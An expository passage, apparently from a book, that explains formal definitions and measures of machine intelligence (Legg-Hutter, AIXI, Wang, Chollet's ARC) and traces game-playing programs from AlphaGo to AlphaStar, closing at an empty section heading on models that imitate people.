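Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions of human intelligence by psychologists and other experts, and condensed them into one phrase: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action.
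- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the next observation and reward, possibly at random.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ.
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score.

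One of their examples is a guessing game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses whether the coins will show zero, one or two heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time and each of the other guesses a quarter of the time. The agent isn't told this and has to learn from its rewards which guess wins most often. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

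Because total reward is capped, slow learning lowers an agent's score. In another example, the agent has two actions, up and down, and earns 2^(−k) in cycle k if its last two actions differed. An agent that earns its first reward in cycle 3 and keeps alternating collects 1/4 in total, while one that starts earning in cycle 10 collects 1/512. The score therefore reflects how quickly an agent learns during the test, but it does not account for anything the agent learned beforehand.

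E contains infinitely many environments, so the formula cannot give them all the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. If a sequence begins 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10 because they assume the rule 2k. The rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but continues with 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10. An agent that assumes simple rules will usually do well under the formula too, because an environment's weight halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. The length of that program is called Kolmogorov complexity. A trillion zeros in a row have a low complexity because a short loop can print them, whereas a long random string has no description much shorter than itself.

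The weights reflect an assumption that simple environments matter more, which the formula does not prove. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score very low on this measure because it is useless outside chess. They rank it below a simple program that records the rewards that followed each action and usually repeats the most rewarding action. This ranking makes sense if intelligence means doing well in many environments. TD-Gammon's trained network would also score badly because it only plays backgammon, though the learning rule that produced it might do better if it could train a new network in each environment.

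### AIXI

In 2000, Hutter had described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. At first, AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible description of its situation and gives each the weight 2^(−K). After each observation, it lowers the weight of environments in which that observation was unlikely. After seeing 2, 4, 6, 8, it would still consider both rules for the sequence but would favor 2k. If the next number were 58, it would rule out 2k. To choose an action, AIXI works through every possible course of future actions and observations, weights each by the remaining environments, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

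No computer can run this procedure. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, we would have to know whether each shorter program ever finishes with the right output, and no general method can determine that. Even if the values of K were known, the search through possible futures would be too large to complete. AIXI is therefore a theoretical ideal. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) presents a prototype for practical testing, which estimates an agent's score from a sample of environments.

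### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

The shortest program for an environment depends on the machine that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. In everyday terms, this is the programming language. Suppose only three environments exist and two agents earn the rewards below.

| Environment | K on machine 1 | Weight | K on machine 2 | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
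|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second | 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 5 | 1/32 | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

On machine 1, agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.253, and agent B scores about 0.291. On machine 2, A scores about 0.466 and B about 0.384. B therefore ranks as more intelligent on machine 1 and A on machine 2, even though neither agent's behavior has changed.

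A theorem limits how much K can change when we switch universal machines. Any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator, so switching lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. For the complexity of a long string, this hardly matters, because 100 extra bits are few in a million. In the Legg-Hutter formula, however, K is an exponent. A difference of one bit doubles or halves a weight, which was enough to reverse the ranking above, and a translator of 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

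Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how severe the effect could be without that condition. In their main construction, they take any computable policy, meaning any way of behaving that a program could carry out, and choose a reference machine that gives a very high weight to a trap. The trap behaves like an ordinary environment as long as the agent follows the policy, but it gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it.

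Suppose AIXI initially assigns a probability of about 99% to being in the trap. The trap and the ordinary environment produce the same observations while AIXI follows the policy, so no evidence can lower that probability. Departing from the policy has only about a 1% chance of earning any reward, so its expected reward is less than 0.01. AIXI will therefore follow the policy as long as the policy's expected reward is above 0.01, even if a far better policy is available. For example, if the policy predicts every third digit of a binary sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI would copy it and be right a third of the time, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

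Leike and Hutter concluded that an AIXI built for one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. They also concluded that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable choice of machine. They called Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a starting belief under which a version of AIXI with fixed limits on program length and computing time never acts.

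Leike and Hutter recognized that these reference machines are contrived, and the formula might still rank a person and Deep Blue in the same order under two ordinary programming languages. But the result does show that the formula cannot rank agents until somebody justifies a choice of machine, and nobody has found a natural one. One attempt ranked machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable answer. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine would limit the distortion, but somebody would still have to pick the standard.

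More exploration can help the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent randomly picks one of its hypotheses, favoring likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent in the situation above would then sometimes leave the policy and learn that there was no trap. This corrects the agent's beliefs but doesn't fix the measure, because the score still depends on the reference machine. Exploration is also risky, because some environments do contain traps.

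### Whether limited resources belong in the definition

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment waits for the agent to act, so a program that takes a century over each move gets the same score as one that takes a second, if both make the same moves. That difference in speed is decisive under Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang describes a system with fixed memory and speed that must accept new tasks at any moment, including tasks for which it has no ready method and too little time, and must handle information that contradicts its beliefs. AIXI does not meet Wang's definition because it never runs short of time or memory.

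Legg and Hutter consider resource limits in a definition to be "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent has them anyway and the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, somebody might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computing, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter also argue that we do not usually judge intelligence relative to resources. A rat that learned and solved problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They would even accept an enormous table of stored answers as intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. They treat efficiency as a separate and important quality.

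The claim that limits are superfluous is true of real agents but not of the formula. Every real agent takes time to choose an action, but this lowers its score only if the environment changes in the meantime. It does in Russell and Subramanian's work on bounded optimality, where letters keep arriving while the program runs. In the Legg-Hutter measure the environment waits for each action, so two agents that make the same choices at very different speeds get the same score, even if only one is fast enough to drive a car.

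Wang requires a system to manage when its resources fall short, and both the rat and the person do. He does not divide ability by brain size, so the rat is a good objection to definitions that do, but not to his. The objection about powerful new computers is also weaker than it looks, because even a computer a trillion times faster than today's would meet problems too large for it, and so could still qualify as intelligent. If a system has enough knowledge and time to solve a problem by a fixed algorithm, Wang calls the result computation and sees no need for the word "intelligence". He thinks this explains why people stop regarding a problem as one of artificial intelligence once somebody has solved it.

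Wang's best argument is that a limited system need not come to resemble an unlimited one as it gains resources. In chess, for example, a player with unlimited time would follow every line to the end of the game and would not need rules of thumb about which moves to ignore. Such rules are a large part of a real player's skill, and studying the unlimited player would not help anyone find them. But Wang's definition only sets a condition for being intelligent and does not provide a score, so it can't be used to judge which of two qualifying systems is better.

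The disagreement is partly about which of two things should be called intelligence. It also matters in practice, because people who take AIXI as the ideal will judge real systems by how closely they approach it. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still treat AIXI as the ideal in 2026, placing "Universal AI" at the end of a continuum and human-level systems at an earlier stage.

### A test with a clock

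In 2010 José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a test that adds time to the universal measure. They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score, although a longer test gives a more reliable one. It begins with very simple environments and short sessions. If the subject earns good rewards, the next environment is more complex; otherwise it is simpler. Each session has a real-time limit, so a subject that thinks slowly gets fewer chances to act. Random behavior earns zero on average in the environments they chose, so fast but aimless activity brings no advantage.

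Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also had to replace K, which no program can compute. They used a measure that the mathematician Leonid Levin had introduced in 1973, and which Legg and Hutter had suggested for the same purpose. It adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

Kt = min over programs p of [length of p + log₂(steps p takes)]

Suppose one program for an environment is 10 bits long and runs for about a billion steps, or 2³⁰, while another is 25 bits long and finishes in 1,024 steps, or 2¹⁰. Levin's measure adds the exponent to the length, giving 40 for the first program and 35 for the second, so the longer program gives the simpler description. K counts only length, so under K the first program would be much simpler. Levin's measure accounts for the time needed to run the environment, while the clock accounts for the agent's thinking time.

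A team that included both researchers gave a simplified version of the test to people and to Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, and they got similar scores. This result is hard to accept as a ranking of general ability. The most likely explanation is that the environments were so small and abstract that people had little opportunity to use their other abilities. The environments also resembled nothing in ordinary life, which suited a program with no prior knowledge. A test's choice of environments can therefore matter as much as its treatment of time.

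### Why bought skill does not count for Chollet

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet rejected a single scale for all possible agents. He argued that human intelligence is broad but specialized, like human physical fitness, which covers running and swimming but not life on Venus. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when the goal is the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet concluded that a measure has to name the range of tasks it covers, and that the only range we can meaningfully assess is tasks relevant to people. His measure openly favors those tasks. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid favoring any species, but their choice of reference machine also favors some tasks over others.

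Chollet mainly objected to tests of skill at tasks the developers know in advance. Developers can produce this skill by writing the solution into the program, or by supplying so much training data that the program has met something close to every situation. His example is a program that stores situations with a suitable action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and takes the same action. A simulator could supply enough examples for this program to master any video game, but the added data would not improve its only ability, which is finding near matches.

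As a real example, he cited OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top players. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found strategies that reliably defeated it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Chollet thought the deep learning of 2019 was broadly similar to the program that finds near matches, though he allowed that later methods might generalize better.

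Chollet distinguishes intelligence from its products. If an engineer solves a puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the engineer did the intelligent work and the program only records the result. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skill.

### Chollet's formula

His formula for the intelligence of a system is:

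I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × D / (P + E)], summed over courses of training C

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that the person making the measurement places on reaching it.
- C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is the chance that the system goes through it.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution's information that the system contains before it starts training.
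- E stands for experience, the share that training adds. It counts only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system.
- D is generalization difficulty, the share still missing if we have only the starting system and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples.

Chollet measures information by program length, as Legg and Hutter do. If the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long and someone with access to the starting system could write it in 800, P is 0.2. Suppose four systems reach the same skill at the same task (the figures are invented).

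| How the system got its skill | P | E | D | D / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few training examples | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Many training examples | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Training that covered every situation | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Developers wrote in the solution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Heavy training lowers the result in two ways, because it increases the experience in the denominator and reduces the difficulty in the numerator. If the priors or training contain the whole solution, the result is zero however well the system performs.

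The formula counts as experience only the examples a learner needs, not every example it sees. Suppose a quick learner needs only the first ten examples and a slow one needs a hundred. If both see all hundred, the formula counts ten for the quick learner and a hundred for the slow one. The formula also leaves out computing time and energy, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) incorporates into a count of actions.

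Chollet's idea of difficulty conflicts with a simple reading of Occam's razor. For example, a program might have to label points on a line after seeing two training examples, −0.75, labeled false, and 0.15, labeled true. The shortest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero". This rule fails if the next point is −0.1 and its correct label is true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one would get it right. Chollet argued that the shortest rule that fits past data may discard information needed for future cases. A Legg-Hutter agent would favor the short rule at first and revise it after the mistake.

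### An ARC puzzle

Along with the formula, Chollet released a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to infer it and apply it to a new grid. The answer must be right in every cell. Different puzzles have different rules, so a solver can't practice one rule and use it throughout.

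In one puzzle, the input grids show green lines on a black background. Some of the lines close around a patch of black, and others leave a gap. In the output grids, every black cell fully enclosed by green has turned yellow, and nothing else has changed. The examples also show that green cells touching only at their corners still count as a closed line. The solver then gets a new grid with lines of other shapes and sizes and has to color the enclosed cells yellow.

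A solver might guess that a black cell turns yellow when it has a green cell on each side. This rule works for an enclosure one cell wide but fails for a bigger one. D measures this kind of gap between training and testing. People can find the right rule because they already understand what "inside" means and see a ring of green cells as one object.

Chollet wanted the puzzles to rely only on this kind of prior knowledge. He took his list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with basic assumptions about objects and how they move, agents with goals, small numbers, and simple geometry. A puzzle that required knowing English or what an arrow means would favor solvers who had learned those things. If every solver starts from the same four kinds of knowledge, the tester can hold P roughly constant instead of measuring it.

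### The difficulty of measuring priors

That solution depends on knowing what people are born with, and Chollet conceded that psychologists have not established the exact list. Adults also bring decades of experience to the puzzles. Someone who has colored in shapes or looked at maps has practiced using the idea of an enclosed area, and no test can remove the effect of that practice.

The problem is worse for a language model. Its training text may include descriptions of similar puzzles, programs that fill enclosed areas, and discussions of the test itself. Chollet's formula counts only relevant information, so a model is not penalized for knowing French history when it solves a grid puzzle. But nobody can say how many bits of a puzzle's solution are already present in a network with billions of weights. To calculate P, we would need the length of the shortest solution, which no program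 can compute in general, and the length of the shortest solution that uses the network. Both lengths depend on the reference machine, so Chollet's formula has the same weakness as Legg and Hutter's.

In practice, ARC replaces the formula with a set of puzzles and rules about what solvers may know. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), this approach risks measuring aptitude at one kind of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. Chollet did not claim that it does; he offered his definition as a useful guide for research and said that others might be valid in other contexts. The argument that extensive training can produce skill without intelligence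 still holds despite these objections, because we can see that a system trained on a million similar puzzles had an advantage even if we don't know exactly how large it was.

### What the definitions imply about human data

If a model learned from records of one doctor's work until it could copy her exactly, mistakes included, it would earn her reward in every environment and get her score under the Legg-Hutter formula. A model that left out some of her mistakes would score higher. The formula gives full credit for skill learned from people, and it sets no ceiling at the human level, because AIXI's score is at least as high as any person's on the same reference machine.

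AIXI also helps to separate two ways human writing could limit a learner. Writers may record facts without working out all their consequences, as Brahe did with the positions of Mars. AIXI has unlimited computation, so it would find them all. Writers may also have failed to make an observation that would distinguish one possible environment from another. Several environments would then fit everything they wrote equally well, and even AIXI would have only its initial weights to choose between them until it acted and observed the result.

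Leike and Hutter's trap shows how an agent could fail to do this. The trap can keep an agent following any computable policy, including one that matches current human practice in medicine or chess. An agent that was nearly certain that every departure from the policy would end in disaster would never collect the observations that could change its beliefs. The theorem shows that such starting beliefs are possible, but it is not evidence that training on human text produces them.

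Wang's definition allows human data as a source of knowledge but requires the system to adapt when that knowledge runs out. A table of experts' answers would fail this requirement no matter how many answers it held. The anytime test ignores what a subject read before the test began, so a model trained on a library of books would be scored on the same terms as one that was not.

Chollet's measure does take account of relevant text that a model absorbed before it met a task. The text adds to the model's priors, so the same performance earns less credit. Self-play games also reduce the credit, because they count as experience even though no person supplied them. A program therefore does not become more intelligent by this measure just because it avoids human data. It also does not have to discover anything new. A child who learns long division from two examples does very well by this measure,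 even though millions of people already know how to do it.

The formula handles discovery less well, because program length ignores running time. A short program can contain the rules of chess and, with a few more lines, could search every possible game and play perfectly, though it would need far longer than the age of the universe. A system that starts with the rules therefore already has most of the information in the shortest perfect solution, so it would earn little credit under the formula for learning to play perfectly in a reasonable time. Similarly, a short program can find a mathematical proof by listing every possible proof until a proof checker accepts one. In both cases the discoverer contributes computation rather than information. Levin's measure would count that computation, but the score would then depend on the reference machine's speed as well as its language.

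## Programs that learned games without human examples, 2016 to 2020

The rules of Go take less than a page. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than the opponent. These rules determine the best moves in every position, but a typical turn allows about 250 legal moves, so no computer can search far enough ahead to find them. Handwritten formulas for scoring positions had worked in chess, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that nobody found rules of thumb that worked well for Go, so programs had to learn from recorded games or from self-play. DeepMind's AlphaGo used both.

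### AlphaGo and move 37

In the first stage of AlphaGo's training, a neural network called the policy network learned to predict the moves in recorded games. Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* reports that there were 100,000 of these games, played by top amateurs. In the second stage, the policy network improved through reinforcement learning by playing against itself. DeepMind also used self-play games to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

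During a match, AlphaGo combined the two networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time. At each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. Q is the average evaluation of the positions the move led to, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss, 0 is an even game and +1 is a certain win. U is a bonus for moves that look promising or that the search has rarely tried.

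The bonus lets the search try moves that people would hardly ever play. If the search has passed through a position 10,000 times and spent 5,000 of those visits on a conventional move with P = 0.5, that move's bonus is about 0.01 when c = 1. A move with P = 0.0001 that the search has never tried has the same bonus, although a person would be 5,000 times less likely to choose it. The search scores an untried move as even, so if the conventional move has looked no better than even so far, the search is about to try the rare one. If the rare move leads to good positions, its Q rises and the search keeps returning to it.

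On March 10, 2016, AlphaGo played the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles. Its 37th move was a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players would normally have chosen the third or fourth. According to Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play it. Bailey reasons in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the search must have rated the move very highly to overcome such a low probability. Google DeepMind reports that Lee had thought AlphaGo was merely a calculator, but said the move changed his mind and called AlphaGo creative. AlphaGo won the game and went on to win the match 4–1.

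The one-in-ten-thousand figure is a network's estimate of human habits, so it does not rule out that a person could have found the move. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated about as unlikely. But move 37 shows that a system trained first by imitation can override what it learned that way if another part of the system evaluates the alternatives.

### The AlphaGo Zero loop

DeepMind removed the imitation stage in 2017. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which has a single network with two outputs: a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result. The network starts with random weights and learns in a loop:

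1. The network receives a position, along with the seven before it, and outputs p and v.
2. The program runs 1,600 simulations from that position, using the formula above. The network evaluates each new position the search reaches, and this evaluation changes the Q of every move that led there.
3. The program turns the number of visits to each move into a new set of probabilities, π, and picks its move from them.
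4. It plays both sides this way until the game ends. The rules determine the winner, which gives a result z of +1 or −1.
5. Training adjusts the network so that p moves toward π and v moves toward z.
6. A new version of the network plays 400 test games against the best earlier version. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the production of games.

Here is an invented position with three legal moves:

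| Move | Network's probability (p) | Visits in the search | Search's probability (π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 400 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 1,100 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.10 | 100 | 0.06 |

The network favored A at first sight, but the search looked at the replies and came to prefer B. Training then reduces this penalty:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The middle term is the usual imitation penalty, except that the network imitates the search instead of a human expert. It is about 1.10 in the example and would fall to 0.78 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. If the network estimated +0.2 for a player who went on to lose, that term would be (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large.

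The search provides better training targets than the network alone because it combines the same network with 1,600 simulations of future play. Once the network has learned to suggest B immediately, the next search starts from a better guess and can use its simulations on finer questions, so the search improves as the network does. Silver and colleagues measured an Elo rating of 3,055 for the finished program's network alone and 5,185 for the network with search. A lead of 200 points on this scale means winning about 75% of games.

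A program that learns from its own evaluations could also make them consistent with each other without making them accurate. Samuel had guarded against this with a fixed bonus for extra pieces, and AlphaGo Zero does so by training on the results of games. Its network starts out random and gives the search almost no useful guidance, but near the end of a game, simulations reach finished positions that the rules can score. Over many games, accurate evaluations spread from these positions to earlier ones, as they did in TD-Gammon. The search is still affected by any error in the network that it doesn't look far enough ahead to expose. Researchers later found that superhuman Go programs badly misjudge certain positions, and even amateurs can exploit these errors to win.

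The loop also avoids Turing's limit on how much information rewards and punishments can carry. A win or a loss provides one bit of information for a whole game. The search adds a full set of target probabilities for every position in the game, computed from the rules without further human input.

### Practice compared with human games

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, using 4 of Google's specialized chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48. In a second run, a larger network played 29 million games over 40 days.

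| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion, 2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (won 60–0 online against top professionals, 2017) | Yes, as a starting point | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | No | 5,185 |

For comparison, the World Economic Forum (2017) put Ke Jie's rating at about 3,700, when he was the highest-rated human player. Ratings from different pools of players are only roughly comparable, though Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie their scale to human play.

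The most useful comparison for the question of human data is between two networks of the same design, one self-taught and one trained on human games. Silver and colleagues trained the second to predict the moves in amateur games from an online Go server, then tested both on professional games. The human-trained network predicted the professional's move 54.3% of the time, and the self-taught network from the three-day run did so 49.0% of the time. But the self-taught network was a much stronger player, overtaking the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. A program can therefore predict human moves better but play worse, which makes sense because imitation training penalizes a network for failing to match the human's move, regardless of who wins the game.

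This does not establish how good imitation could get, because the human-trained network learned from amateurs, and one trained on the best professionals might have done better. It also does not show that human games do lasting harm. AlphaGo Master began with human games, continued with the same reinforcement learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, and far surpassed every human. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11, but human games may not be what held Master back, because it also kept features and playing rules that people had designed.

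AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, like a beginner, and after 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. It found standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer variations that were previously unknown, according to Silver and colleagues. It understood "ladders", long zigzag chases that end in a capture, only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early.

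### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaGo Zero still used one special fact about Go, that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed it and applied nearly identical settings to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board. They trained a separate copy of the new program, AlphaZero, for each game and played matches of 100 games:

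| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | 60 | – | 40 |

Critics complained that the match settings handicapped Stockfish, a leading chess program. DeepMind responded in 2018 with a 1,000-game match under revised conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing better moves to examine. This fits Newell and Simon's view that the amount of search is not a measure of intelligence.

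In test games during training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours. Over that time, 5,000 chips were used just to generate training games, which would have taken a single chip more than two years. Whether AlphaZero learned quickly therefore depends on whether we count hours, games or compute.

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each imagined move. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned to predict the results of moves instead. One part of its network turns what the program observes into an internal state, a list of numbers. Another part takes that state and a possible action, and predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward. A third part supplies move probabilities and an estimate of future reward, as in AlphaZero. Training adjusts the network so that its predictions better match the rewards the program received and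 the move probabilities its search produced. The internal state does not have to resemble the board, as long as it leads to good predictions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go. It also set a new record across 57 Atari video games without being given rules to use in its search. People had still supplied a simulator that enforced the rules of every game it played, so MuZero learned to predict consequences from the simulator's output.

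### AlphaStar's human start

DeepMind returned to imitating human players for its next large game project, StarCraft II. In this game, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. A game involves thousands of actions, each chosen from an enormous number of possibilities. A program that acts at random will almost never carry out anything resembling a plan, so it learns little from winning or losing about which strategies are worth developing.

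AlphaStar (2019), a program that plays StarCraft, began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games. Imitation alone made it better than about 84% of ranked players. It then trained in a league of programs, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the others. Ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies in StarCraft, because one strategy may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Throughout league training, the training process also penalized AlphaStar for straying too far from human play. It finished above 99.8% of ranked players. In DeepMind's tests, versions trained without the human games did far worse.

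AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players, so it surpassed nearly all the players whose games it learned from, though this rank does not show that it could beat the best of them. The AlphaStar results also show that self-play from scratch, which worked well in Go, can fail in another game with an equally clear winner.

| Program | Human games | Rules used in its search | Other human inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
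| AlphaGo | Recorded expert games | Yes | Final scoring, handmade Go features |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | Yes | Final scoring, board symmetries |
| AlphaZero | None | Yes | Final scoring, a way to encode each game's positions and moves |
| MuZero | None | Only the legal moves in the current position | A simulator, final scoring or game points |
| AlphaStar | 971,000 replays | It did not search | A simulator, the result of each game, opening plans taken from replays |

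### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People might be able to learn what a self-taught program has discovered, though they already know some of it. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts had counterparts in the program's network, although it was trained without human games. So those concepts are evidently not just customs that players pass on to one another.

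Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. To check whether such concepts were likely to exist, they first fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and counted the independent directions in which the network's internal activity varied for each set. In two late layers, the activity varied in more directions for AlphaZero's games than for the human games. This is only an indirect sign of extra concepts, but they used it to decide where to search.

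They then compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with lines its search had rejected. A candidate concept was a direction in the network's activity that scored at least as high along the chosen line as along the rejected ones, move after move. Two filters removed most of the noise:

- **Can it be taught?** The researchers showed examples of the concept to another program that did not know it, and kept the concept only if the program got better at such positions.
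- **Is it new?** They kept concepts that the activity from AlphaZero's games could express better than the activity from human games.

In one resulting puzzle, White's queen and rooks are in position to attack Black's weakened king. Most players would take a pawn or piece with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen, the first step in moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only way to keep White's advantage.

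Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. In the earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), each player worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three phases. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The players found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last phase than in the first.

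The study had only four players, and some of their gain could have come from practice with an unusual type of puzzle. The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is a good standard in chess only because AlphaZero is so much stronger than any person. The concepts were rarely completely unfamiliar, and according to Schut and colleagues, they often combined known ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. These combinations were still new to the players, which suggests that "recombination" can include discoveries that the best experts had missed.

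### "The Bitter Lesson" and its limits

Richard Sutton, who had given temporal-difference learning its general form, drew on results like these in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) to argue that over 70 years of research "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He meant search and learning. He argued that researchers tend to work as if computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years a general method that can use the extra power overtakes the handcrafted one. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* gives the example of chess, where brute-force search on special hardware beat programs built around expert knowledge.

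AlphaGo Zero fits this history, but its improvement did not come only from more computation. Silver and colleagues found that a better type of network added over 600 Elo points, and that combining the two networks into one added about 600 more. People designed both changes, though neither contained knowledge of Go. Sutton's lesson is also mainly about knowledge that researchers write into programs, and it leaves open whether a general method should learn from human examples or from its own practice. AlphaGo's first stage already applied a general method to human data.

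In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist DeLong (2025) asks how many problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to hold. Board games are about as favorable a case as there is. The AlphaGo Zero paper describes its approach as most directly applicable to games in which both players see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss.

Such games have complete rules, so a program can work out exactly what a move does before playing it. A chemist can't work out a new drug's effect on a patient this way, and a learned model like MuZero's would need data from many patients first. Trials in a game also take very little time. If each of AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games had been a day-long experiment, running them one after another would have taken over 13,000 years. Finally, a finished game has an undisputed result, whereas people may disagree for decades about whether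 an economic policy worked.

Formal mathematics shares most of these advantages, since a proof checker has exact rules, takes little compute and clearly accepts or rejects each proof. However, formal mathematics has no opponent. In self-play, a program always faces a player of about its own strength, so the problems become harder as it improves. A list of unproved theorems does not provide this gradual increase in difficulty, since some may be easy and others far out of reach.

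## How a model that imitates people can outperform them, 2020 to 2025

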